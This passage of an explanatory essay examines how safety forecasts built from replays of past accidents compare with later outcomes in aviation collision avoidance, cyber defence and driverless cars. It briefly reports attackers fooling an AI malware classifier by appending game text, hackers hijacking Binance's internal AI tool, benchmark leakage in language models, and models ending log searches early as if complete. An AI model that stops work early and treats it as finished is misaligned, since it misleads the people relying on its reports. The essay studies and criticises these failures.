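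*Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, a NASA study that followed the collision, collected pilots' opinions of lower limits. All 12 pilots wanted the limits changed and said they would have followed the commands in the scenarios. That is encouraging, but the researchers chose scenarios with a genuine threat, and the pilots discussed the commands without having to land a plane at the same time. The FAA's compliance figures suggest that people overestimate how reliably they would obey.

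### The dispute in Congress

The simulations became evidence in a political argument. The NTSB recommended ADS-B In with audible alerts wherever aircraft must broadcast their positions, and ACAS X (the family that includes ACAS Xa and Xr) for aircraft that must now carry TCAS. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which included a broad ADS-B In requirement, in December 2025, but the bill fell one vote short in the House on 24 February 2026.

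House leaders preferred their own ALERT Act, which covered more of the board's recommendations but required receivers on fewer aircraft. Two days after the vote, the NTSB (2026) wrote to lawmakers that it could not support that bill as introduced, and cited the 59- and 35-second alerts. AVweb's *NTSB*, a news article about the letter, reports that lawmakers worried about cost and described ADS-B In as "emerging technology". That description is hard to defend because American Airlines already had the equipment on more than 300 planes.

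The better argument for the House's emphasis is that commands help a pilot more than a display does. In AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance*, Scott O'Brien of Reliable Robotics, a developer of uncrewed aircraft, calls TCAS II the more robust technology because it tells the pilot how to avoid the other aircraft. But O'Brien also supports wider use of ADS-B In, and the two approaches overlap, since ACAS X needs an ADS-B receiver. The Air Current puts the cost of systems like ACAS X at ten or more times that of a traffic display, and no airliner yet carries such a system.

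The House passed the ALERT Act in April. By mid-November, according to *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026), negotiators had settled the civilian terms but not the military ones. They announced a final agreement on 7 December 2026. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that aircraft that must broadcast their positions would also need a working receiver by the end of 2031. *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) adds that routine military flights would lose their exemption from broadcasting. For ACAS X, the agreement requires only that the FAA draw up a plan. Neither chamber had voted on the final text at the time of the announcement, but the negotiators expected to pass it in a year-end package.

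If the law passes, it will require the equipment whose benefit in the replay depends on how pilots respond to a warning, and postpone the equipment that gives them an instruction. That may be sensible, since receivers are cheap and available now. But nobody should expect the law to prevent 90% of such collisions, because that figure is for a modified ACAS Xa.

### How ACAS X chooses a command

TCAS II follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. For ACAS X, engineers specified how aircraft tend to move and how bad each outcome is, and a computer worked out the best advice for every situation. It used dynamic programming, a method closely related to the reinforcement learning behind many AI systems. During flight, ACAS X looks up the advice in a large table and does not learn.

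A situation s includes the height difference between the two aircraft, how fast each is climbing or descending, the time until they would meet horizontally, and any command already in force. The lowest expected cost from that situation onwards is

J(s) = min<sub>a</sub> [c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) J(s′)],

where a is a possible piece of advice (including silence), c is its immediate cost, and p is the probability that situation s′ comes next. The computer starts from the moment when the aircraft would meet and works backwards.

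Suppose a near-collision has a penalty of 1 and a command has a penalty of 0.01. If a command would cut the chance of a near-collision from 3% to 0.5%, the expected penalty is 0.03 without the command and 0.015 with it, so the system gives the command. If the chance would fall only from 0.8% to 0.1%, the expected penalty is 0.008 without the command and 0.011 with it, so the system gives no command. Designers who want fewer false alarms can raise the penalty for a command and recompute the table.

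The quality of the table, and of any test of it, depends on the probabilities. Real collisions are too rare to test on, so researchers collect radar recordings of aircraft that came close to each other and fit a statistical model, called an encounter model, of how the two aircraft's speeds, turns and climbs vary together. They can draw as many artificial encounters from the model as they need. To test the latest version of TCAS II, for example, engineers generated 500,000. Researchers run each encounter with and without the system, and vary which aircraft carries it and how the pilots respond.

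Flight Safety Foundation described early simulations in which ACAS X appeared 10 to 20 times better at avoiding near-collisions. According to the NTSB, the FAA later estimated a 20% improvement in safety over TCAS II, with 65% fewer alerts. The two estimates may not measure quite the same thing.

The 90% from the Washington replay comes from an encounter in which TCAS II could give no command at all, so almost any system that gave one would look far better. Across a broad set of encounters, TCAS II already prevents most near-collisions, so a better system can improve only on the rest. The Washington simulation also changed the altitude limit. Quoting the 90% as the benefit of replacing TCAS II would mistake the result of one carefully chosen failure for the average.

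### The risk ratio

Encounter models also let researchers count new harms. The standard measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = near-collisions with the system / near-collisions without it.

The numerator of the risk ratio counts two kinds of near-collision. Unresolved near-collisions would have happened anyway, and the system failed to prevent them. Induced near-collisions happen only because of the system, for instance when a command sends an aircraft into the path of another that would have passed safely. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 simulated encounters are near-collisions without the system. With it, 70 of them still happen, and 30 new ones occur among the other 99,000. The risk ratio is 0.10, made up of 0.07 unresolved and 0.03 induced. In the earlier formula for harm, the unresolved part is 1 − P and the induced part is N/H. A replay of only the original 1,000 near-collisions would miss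 the induced part.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, limits the risk ratio for these systems to 0.18 if the other aircraft has no such system, and to 0.04 if it has one and its pilots respond. The induced part can't be larger than the total, so in the second case a system that meets the standard induces at most 4 near-collisions for every 100 that would have happened without it.

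If the other aircraft has a system but its pilots do not respond, the maximum rises to 0.32, which is higher than if the aircraft had no system. This is probably because the two systems coordinate a plan in which one aircraft climbs and the other descends, and that plan can be worse than none if only one crew follows it.

In July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were both at 36,000 feet on crossing paths over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS told the airliner to climb and the cargo plane to descend, but a controller told the airliner to descend, and its crew followed the controller. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, killing 71 people. Without TCAS, the cargo plane would presumably have stayed level, and the airliner would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The collision therefore counts as induced, even though the system's command was reasonable.

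A risk ratio therefore depends heavily on how the simulated pilots respond. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, criticise models that give pilots the same chance of responding in every encounter. Suppose pilots obey 70% of commands overall, but only 40% of those given in encounters that would otherwise end in a near-collision, perhaps because many of these happen near the ground. If obeying always prevents the near-collision, a simulation based on the average would still have 30% of the near-collisions, when the true figure is 60%.

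Averages can also hide rare situations in which the system's advice is wrong. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues derived mathematical conditions under which a command is safe, and found that the version of ACAS X then under development gave advice that conflicted with them in some cases. A random sample of encounters might include very few such cases. An encounter model can also become outdated, because helicopter routes or drones can change the mix of encounters after its radar data were collected.

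Real experience with TCAS II has broadly matched the favourable simulations. The Air Current reports that the Washington crash was the first mid-air collision of an American commercial airliner since the system became mandatory in 1993. The FAA credits TCAS II with part of a 90% fall in the risk of such collisions. Air traffic control also improved over those decades, so the system's share of the fall is uncertain.

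### Terrain warnings and automatic recovery

Before two older technologies went into service, researchers replayed past accidents to forecast their effects. Enough time has passed to compare those forecasts with what happened. Both technologies are meant to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

American airlines had to install the original terrain warning system in the mid-1970s. It measured the height above the ground directly below, so it could give little notice of a steep mountain ahead. An enhanced version, introduced in 1996, compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. That year, the Volpe Center, a US government research institute, studied 44 crashes into terrain by turbine-powered aircraft and concluded that the original system could have prevented 33 of them (75%) and the enhanced one 42 (95%). In 2000, the FAA required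 the enhanced system on most turbine-powered passenger planes and gave operators several years to comply.

Airliner crashes of this kind have since become much rarer, so the forecast was right about the direction. It is harder to say how much of the decline is due to the warnings, because navigation and pilot training improved too. The 95% figure also depended on pilots responding, and some of the later crashes happened because they didn't. In May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia was heading for a mountain when its terrain warning sounded, 38 seconds before impact. The captain assumed that the map was faulty and switched the system off, and all 45 people on board died. Indonesian investigators replayed the flight in a simulator and found that the crew could still have escaped 24 seconds after the first warning.

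The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on American F-16 fighters acts whether or not the pilot believes the aircraft is in danger. It continuously predicts the path of an emergency recovery and compares it with a terrain map. It takes control at the last moment when recovery is still possible, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. This matters most for pilots who have passed out in a tight turn, because they can't respond to a warning.

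The Air Force began to install the system in 2014 and expected it to save about 10 pilots and 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16. By mid-2019, it had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft, according to Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, a pace that would exceed the forecast. Counting a save assumes that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but that assumption is often unusually secure. In 2016, for example, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a steep dive, and the system recovered the aircraft, which would very likely have crashed without it.

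Taking control from a pilot near the ground could also cause new crashes, so the designers put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. The system therefore waits until the last moment, when an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Test pilots also flew hard manoeuvres close to the ground to check that it did not interfere. The forecast probably proved accurate because the designers dealt with new harms separately, and because the steps that made the warning fail in Indonesia no longer depended on a person.

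### AI controllers

Researchers are testing AI systems as air traffic controllers, mostly on invented conflicts or ordinary traffic rather than past accidents. In 2024, Justas Andriuškevičius and Junzi Sun gave language models control of simulated aircraft that were about to come too close. The best set-up resolved all but one of 120 conflicts, some with four aircraft. Project Bluebird, which includes the air traffic company NATS and the Alan Turing Institute, is testing AI controllers in a simulated copy of British airspace.

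A fair replay of the Washington collision with an AI controller would need to reproduce the radio problems. The controller was handling both planes and helicopters, with 12 aircraft on frequency about 90 seconds before the crash, and exchanged 29 radio messages with pilots in the last two minutes. A simulated AI controller would have no trouble keeping track of 12 aircraft. But 17 seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, and the crew did not hear it because someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds during the message. Earlier, poor reception had cut the word "circling" from a message about the jet's route. An AI that gave the same instructions over the same radio could fail in the same way. If the simulator delivered every message perfectly, the AI could appear to prevent a collision that it would not have prevented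 over the real radio.

A cautious AI could avoid the problem by never letting helicopters rely on seeing the jets, and by keeping the two 1.5 miles apart laterally or 500 feet apart vertically, as the standard rules for that airspace require. This would work every time in a replay of the crash. On an ordinary evening, it would mean holding helicopters back and sending airliners around for another approach, which adds traffic and work. The replay may also suffer from temporal leakage, because a language model trained since the crash may be able to identify the helicopter involved before the replay begins.

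## Cyber defence: past attacks, known endings and opponents who adapt

Temporal leakage, in which an AI already knows how a past event ended, is a particular problem in cyber defence because security companies study every large attack and publish their findings so that others can protect themselves. Cyber defence also involves opponents who, unlike tumours, look for ways around the software that detects them.

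### How knowledge of the ending gets in

In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in updates to a network-management program from the American company SolarWinds. Thousands of organisations installed the updates, and nobody noticed the code until December, about nine months later. If a company replays the logs of that breach to an AI defender and it raises the alarm within a minute, there are at least three possible explanations.

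If the AI system classifies files, its developers may have trained it on the malicious update. If it relies on detection rules, it probably includes the ones that the security company FireEye published when it disclosed the attack. If it is a language model, it was trained on many articles about the breach and may recognise the web domain that the malicious code contacted.

It is legitimate for a product to use knowledge of old attacks, and that knowledge makes it better. But defenders had no such rules or articles in 2020, and they won't have them for the next new attack.

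### Splitting the data by date

The usual remedy is to train the AI only on material from before a cut-off date and test it only on later material. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much difference this makes for programs that detect malicious Android apps. They used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and two well-known classifiers, Drebin and MaMaDroid.

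Researchers had usually shuffled all their apps, trained a classifier on most of them and tested it on the rest. Malicious apps come in families of similar apps, so a shuffled training set contains a relative of almost every app in the test. In real use, new families keep appearing that the classifier was not trained on.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that the classifier flags). The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect score is 1.

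| How the researchers split the apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled across all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

If precision and recall are equal, a score of 0.91 means the classifier catches 91 of 100 malicious apps and raises 9 false alarms. At 0.58, it catches 58 and raises 42 false alarms.

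The second row shows a less obvious kind of leakage. If the harmless apps are newer than the malicious ones, a classifier can do well by learning which Android features are recent, without learning what makes an app malicious.

Leakage does not explain all of the fall in the last row, because the classifiers also went two years without an update, which a real company would not allow. But updates may not fully solve the problem, because the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. The date split also slightly favours the classifiers. Pendlebury and colleagues labelled apps using antivirus verdicts, which take about a year to settle, so a developer at the end of 2014 would not yet have had reliable labels for that year's newest apps.

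A date split also doesn't help if the mix of cases is unrealistic. When 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malicious, the two classifiers scored 0.94 and 0.96 even with a correct date split. A program that flags every app without looking at it would score 0.95 on the same test, but only 0.18 if a realistic 10% of the apps were malicious.

### An old model against later outbreaks

Testing a finished product is simpler, because a tester can take an old version and stop it from updating. SE Labs, a British testing company, did this with CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around an AI model. Its *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018) used a model from May 2015 with no internet connection. The testers exposed it to 45 malicious files that first appeared 11 to 33 months later, including WannaCry, the ransomware that hit British hospitals in May 2017. It stopped 43 of them.

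Cylance treated this as support for its claim since 2012 that AI can protect organisations from threats years before they exist, according to BlackBerry (2018), which later bought Cylance. The claim seems fair for these files. Nobody in 2015 could have trained a model on WannaCry or written a rule for it, and SE Labs checked the model's age from its digital signature. Cylance chose which old model to submit and paid for the test, but the testers picked the files themselves and got similar results with three later models.

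The files are the weaker part. They came from nine famous families, with five variants of each, so they are closer to nine separate tests than to 45. The average lead of 25 months also overstates the model's foresight, because SE Labs measured it by the first sighting of each file rather than of its family. For example, SE Labs dates the Petya ransomware to early 2016, less than a year after the model, but credits the model with a lead of 25 to 29 months because the variants in the test were newer. The model had still never seen the Petya family.

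False alarms are another open question. The testers downloaded 50 popular applications and visited 50 popular websites, and the model blocked only a spreadsheet viewer that came bundled with unwanted code. This check is useful because a product that blocks everything would also have stopped all 45 threats. But a model that wrongly blocks one harmless program in 100 would still have a 60% chance of making no mistakes on 50 programs, and in a company that uses 2,000 different programs it would block about 20. Those would probably be obscure programs that the company wrote for itself, not popular downloads.

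Freezing the model also can't show what attackers would have done if more of their targets had used it. Criminals can buy a security product and keep altering their file until it gets through. WannaCry's creators had little reason to do this with Cylance, then a fairly small company. In 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber showed how attackers might have done it. They added strings of text from a popular video game to the end of malicious files, and Cylance's model accepted most of the files as harmless. An old model that nobody updates is especially easy to attack this way, because attackers can keep reusing a trick that works.

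### Language models on recorded attacks

Most current replays in cyber defence test language models as analysts. The model gets the logs of a recorded attack and a tool for searching them, and has to work out what happened.

For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, one of the best-known tests, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) from Microsoft and Pennsylvania State University recorded eight staged attacks on a fictional company that Microsoft uses to demonstrate its products. They turned the records into 589 questions. Each question gives the model one alert and asks about something further along the same attack. A model gets full marks for the right answer and part marks for finding steps towards it. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o4-mini, averaged 0.368 out of 1, and Microsoft later reported about 0.56 for GPT-5.

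SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* objects that eight well-studied attacks on one tidy network are far from the confusion of real security work. It adds that such tests rarely check properly whether the models have already seen the material, and that using one language model to grade another invites gaming. SentinelOne sells competing security products, but its objections seem fair. The logs in ExCyTIn-Bench also come from Microsoft's security tools, so a good score might not carry over to a company that uses other tools.

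*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) is harder because it gives models no questions to answer. It combines recordings of 106 attack procedures into longer campaigns, and changes the dates and the names of people and machines so that models are less likely to recognise the attacks. Each model had to search 75,000 to 135,000 log records and flag the exact times of the malicious events. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of these events on average.

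To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events for every tactic. A tactic is an attacker's purpose at a given stage, such as stealing passwords or moving to another computer. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that threshold for five of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it for none.

News reports gave a much higher figure for what seems to be nearly the same test. Claude Opus 4.6 detected an average of 46% of the attack evidence per tactic, according to *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail* (Williams, 2026). Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports both a coverage score of 0.46 and 4.49% of events found. Both figures can be right if some tactics leave far more traces than others. Suppose one tactic produces 10 malicious events and the model finds 9, while another produces 990 and the model finds 20. The average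 per tactic is 46%, but the model has found only 2.9% of all the events.

The 3.8% therefore probably makes the models look worse than they were. An analyst who spots a few of the 990 events may not need the rest to know that something is wrong. Every model also missed at least one whole tactic, which is more serious. Some stopped early, treating the search as complete.

The benchmark comes from Simbian, which sells AI security products and so has an interest in showing that a model alone isn't enough. Its chief executive told Williams that Simbian achieves 95% accuracy for its customers by surrounding the models with extra software. That may be true, but accuracy on customers' alerts is a different measure from the benchmark score. The benchmark's answer key is based on Sigma rules, detection rules that security researchers share publicly, so it omits malicious events that no rule covers.

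These results are also getting old, because developers have released much stronger models since April. The 11 models tested included Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek 3.2, according to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models*. Some newer models scored far higher on another recorded attack, but those tests also show how much leakage can affect scores.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on a training exercise that the software company Splunk made public years ago. In the exercise, intruders deface a company's website and infect it with ransomware. There are 31 scored questions, and people have published solutions to them. The researchers first gave each model the logs and search tools, and blocked web pages that contained the solutions. They then asked some of the models the same questions without logs or tools.

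| Model | Score with logs and tools | Score from the questions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 54.9% |

A model that answers half the questions about a break-in without seeing any evidence was very probably trained on text about it. Some answers may be easy to guess, but three models scored below 20%, which suggests that few are. Kassianik and colleagues more cautiously call the pattern consistent with leakage, and don't claim to know how it arose.

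Subtracting the second column from the first would be wrong, because Claude Opus 4.8 might have found all of its answers in the logs even if it had never read the solutions. The test can't show whether it would have. A low score in the second column doesn't rule out leakage, because a model might remember nothing from the question alone and still recognise the attack once it sees a familiar file name in the logs.

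The gap between about 4% on one benchmark and 94% on the other also partly reflects how much help the models got. Splunk's questions tell the model what to look for, and for 23 of the 31, the researchers also supplied answers to earlier questions. Chona and colleagues gave no such help. Recent models seem to be good at investigating a break-in when somebody asks the right questions, but it is much less clear how well they find one that nobody has noticed. To test that fairly, researchers would need recordings of attacks that happened after the model's training ended and that nobody has written about.

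### Emulating known attackers

MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK, the source of the tactics in Simbian's benchmark. It also runs the best-known tests of commercial security products. Its staff choose a real group of hackers, study published reports of the group's attacks and write a script that imitates them. They then carry it out on a laboratory network protected by one company's product, and record which steps the product detected and how much detail it gave the analyst. In the detection tests, companies have had to switch off automatic blocking so that the script can run to the end.

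Companies like to advertise perfect scores in these tests, but MITRE doesn't name a winner, and there are good reasons not to treat the results as a ranking of safety. The scripts come from published reports that the companies have read too, and in several rounds they knew in advance which group MITRE would imitate. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) notes that the published results don't disclose the specific changes companies make to their settings to improve their scores. A customer who installs the same product may therefore get quite different results.

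MITRE's tests also did not measure false alarms until 2024. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of security teams that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which about 0.01%, or between 2 and 13 a day, belonged to real attacks. A product could detect every step of MITRE's script and still be of little use if security teams missed those alerts among the false ones.

### When the AI blocks step three

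A script or a recording has a more basic weakness, which is that the attacker can't change course. Suppose the log of a past breach contains five steps:

1. An employee opens an infected attachment, and the attacker takes control of the employee's laptop.
2. The attacker explores the company's network from the laptop.
3. The attacker copies an administrator's password from the laptop's memory.
4. The attacker uses the password to log in to a file server.
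5. The attacker copies the customer records.

When researchers replay a past breach with an AI defender, the AI might block step three, where the original attacker got a password. Steps four and five are still in the log, but they no longer make sense without that password. If the researchers keep replaying the log, the AI may get credit for detecting a login that could not have happened. If they stop at step three and count the breach as prevented, they assume that the attacker would have given up.

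A real attacker would still control the laptop and might look for an unpatched server, send the administrator a convincing email from the employee's account, or wait for the weekend. The attacker might also make a mistake and get caught. We can't tell from the log which would happen, because step three worked in the original breach and the attacker had no reason to try anything else.

The size of the problem depends on what happens after the block. Let f be the chance that an attempt gets past the AI, and e the chance that the defenders throw the attacker out after an attempt that fails. If the attacker keeps trying until one of these happens, and the chances stay the same, the attacker succeeds with probability

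s = f / (f + (1 − f)e).

Suppose f is 10%, so a replay of many such breaches gives a prevented share of 90%. If the defenders throw the attacker out after half of the failed attempts, the attacker succeeds 18% of the time. If they do so after only one failed attempt in ten, the attacker succeeds 53% of the time. If they never do, the attacker always gets through eventually. The replay estimates f but gives no information about e, which depends on whether anyone reads the AI's alert and how thoroughly they clean up.

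*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (Cai, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) proposes a replay modelled on the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. To limit hindsight, the AI may use only the data that a real security team would have had, including late and false alerts, and it has to report at regular stages during the attack. One of its tasks is to recommend how to contain the attack. Even under these rules, a recording can't show whether the attackers would have found a way around the recommended measures. The attack is also one of the most famous ransomware attacks, so accounts of it may well be in a language model's training data.

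### Tests with live attackers

The alternative is a closed-loop test, in which the attacker reacts to the defence. Companies have long hired "red teams" of hackers to play the attacker, but skilled people are expensive and no two teams attack in the same way. Software can now play that role and repeat the test many times.

Prinos and Brush, who work for the security company Horizon3.ai, built such a test around their employer's product NodeZero, which breaks into networks by itself. NodeZero attacked a laboratory network of eight computers protected by Microsoft Defender, a widely used commercial product. A language model chose Defender's security settings before the attack. After each attack, which took an hour or two, the model received the results and chose new settings for the next round.

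The test showed how hard it can be to tell which defence stopped an attack. As alerts from earlier rounds piled up, Defender automatically began to treat the laboratory computers as high-risk, locked accounts and stopped NodeZero's attacks, so several rounds in a row produced almost no results. Someone who looked only at the failed attacks could have concluded that the language model had chosen excellent settings.

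Prinos and Brush now clear the old alerts between experiments. This makes the comparison between language models fairer, but a real company would benefit from keeping the alerts, since a security product should be more sensitive after several recent attacks. They present the work mainly as a method and do not claim that eight computers represent a whole company. NodeZero is also only one attacker with its own methods, so a defence that learns to beat it might do badly against another. Earlier tests with live attackers used simulated networks or open-source security tools, which are easier to inspect but lack the automatic responses that caused the problem here.

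A live attack is also not a replay of anything that happened. One compromise would be to copy the network from a real breach, rerun the recorded steps until the AI blocks one, and then let a live attacker take over. This would keep the link to a real failure and give a rough estimate of how often a blocked attacker finds another way in.

### The Binance theft

In the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, a blocked attacker adapted. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the company's account of the months before the theft.

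In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's passwords. A replay that ended there would have counted the attack as prevented. But the hackers had already learned what the engineer's job was and who the engineer's colleagues were.

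In September, they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer. After several interviews, they asked the engineer to download a coding test onto a work computer. The test contained malware that the computer's security tools failed to detect. On 20 October, they used that computer to get into one of Binance's internal AI tools, and through it they took over the computers of two engineers who worked on the wallets, including the engineer from June. Nine days later, they used that engineer's credentials to attack the system that authorises payments, and emptied the first wallets within four minutes.

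Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. The FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies it.

Replaying earlier thefts would not have revealed the danger from the AI tool. In February 2025, for example, hackers whom the FBI also linked to TraderTraitor stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. In a replay of that theft, an AI defender might spot the intruders early, but the recorded hackers would never try to take over the defender, because it wasn't there when they attacked. An AI tool with access to many employees' computers gives attackers a new way into the company, and a record of human failures leaves out the harms that could follow.

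It is harder to say how much the tool contributed to this theft. The hackers already controlled one engineer's computer and knew whom they wanted to reach, so they might have found another route without the tool. Binance has since rebuilt it and its access controls, which suggests it considers the weakness serious. But it is also spending more on AI to detect attacks. That spending could still be a good decision, since Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks this year.

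Security experts disagree about what part AI played on the attackers' side. Ori Segal, who runs a company that detects suspicious activity in video calls, told The Jerusalem Post that only the victim's AI was new (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). The fake recruiter, the tampered tool and the stolen credentials were old methods, he said, and none of them required an AI model.

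Others suspect that the hackers also had AI. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe North Korean groups use it to research targets and deceive people. *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports similar suspicions about TraderTraitor's recent techniques. In *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, Roberts (2026) expects AI to make such thefts much worse soon.

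The two sides contradict each other less than it seems, because hackers can use AI for work that doesn't require it. A language model could have helped write the fake recruiter's messages, and the logs would look the same. But the suspicions are about the group's methods in general, and the articles reporting them appeared on 2 November, the day before Binance published its account. Binance has confirmed only one use of AI in the theft, the hijacking of its own tool.

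## How driving forecasts compared with later road records

Driverless taxis have now driven hundreds of millions of miles, enough to check forecasts made from past crashes. Researchers made two well-known forecasts by classifying crash records, without running any driving software. Both predicted much smaller benefits than Waymo's replay of the Chandler crashes did.

### Two forecasts and a reply

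The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its forecast in 2020. It used 5,471 crashes from 2005 to 2007, according to Mueller's *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (2022). Someone called an ambulance to each crash, and at least one vehicle needed a tow. Mueller and colleagues sorted the drivers' errors into five kinds: perceiving, predicting, planning and deciding, carrying out a manoeuvre, and incapacitation through drink, drugs, illness or sleep.

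They then imagined that every vehicle was automated, had perfect sensors and never malfunctioned, but otherwise made the same choices as people. Such cars would prevent the crashes that involved only perception errors (23%) and those with an incapacitated driver (10%), about a third of the total.

The word "only" lowers the forecast because many crashes in the database had several causes. In one, a car with bald rear tyres skidded off a wet bend while going too fast for the conditions. If a driver was both distracted and speeding, the crash counts as one that automated cars might still have. But an attentive driver at the same speed might have braked in time, so the forecast is probably too low even for cars that speed.

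The assumption that automated cars would speed and break rules as people do matters more. PAVE, a campaign whose members develop such cars, objected in its *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020) that engineers can program a car never to do either. PAVE attributed 38% of crashes to speeding and law-breaking and added this to the IIHS figure, which it gave as 34%, for a total of 72%.

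The data don't quite support that sum. The 38% adds speeding (23%) and illegal manoeuvres (15%), but some drivers may have done both. Many of these crashes also involved another kind of error, such as a misjudged gap or a bad swerve, that a car keeping to the speed limit could still make. PAVE was right that the result depends on how designers program the cars, but IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) had already made that point. Its forecast of a third was for cars that "drive too much like people".

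*Estimated crash avoidance with the hypothetical introduction of automated vehicles* (Pilet, Vernet and Martin, 2021) covers all 3,702 fatal crashes in France in 2011 and a one-in-twenty sample of crashes with injuries. The researchers matched each crash to a standard diagram of how the road users had met. Eight experts then estimated, for each diagram, the probability that a fully automated car would have avoided the crash. They forecast that replacing all cars with automated ones would reduce fatal crashes by 56%, or by 63% if the more optimistic experts were right wherever the group disagreed.

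The researchers assumed that automated cars never cause a crash, so they counted every single-car crash as prevented. These crashes account for 27 of the 56 percentage points in the forecast reduction. About a quarter of the fatal crashes were too complicated to judge or involved no car, and treating all of them as unprevented lowers the forecast reduction. Among the types of crash the researchers did assess, the reduction is about 75%.

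### Waymo's record

Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a web page that the company updates regularly, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone, and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed someone, than Waymo's benchmark for human drivers on the same kinds of streets. They had about three of these more serious crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. Both percentages include crashes that other drivers caused.

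The main outside check is *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). The study began with the 1,692 reports that companies filed with the federal government from July 2021 to December 2024, many of them about minor bumps. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The study then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, had a human at the wheel or were not really crashes, which left 736.

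The three researchers then read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. At least two of them had to agree, or all three discussed the case. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways, had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The table compares the results by city with Waymo's own.

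| City | Miles in the IIHS study | Waymo crashes | IIHS: all police-reportable crashes | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| Austin | 0.56 million | 2 | 3% higher | 84% lower |

The Austin result in the IIHS study is almost meaningless, because Waymo had only just started driving there. Its cars had two crashes, compared with the 1.9 expected at the human rate over the same distance. One fewer crash would have changed the result from "3% higher" to "48% lower". Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in the city, so its later figure is much more reliable.

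### Building a human benchmark

The gap between estimates of the human crash rate in San Francisco is harder to explain. Waymo puts the rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put it at 1.27. Some of the difference comes from how they handle under-reporting. Waymo raises the human rate by almost half to allow for unreported injury crashes, while Teoh and colleagues leave the human rate unadjusted and remove minor crashes from Waymo's data.

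A more than threefold gap remains, and location probably explains much of it. The IIHS study used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo hardly drove. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars spend most time, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. This seems fairer in principle, but it makes the result depend on a model of where crashes happen. Federal estimates of human mileage are also uncertain. In 2024 they rose by 29% for San Francisco and fell by 18% for Phoenix, and Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in how the states report.

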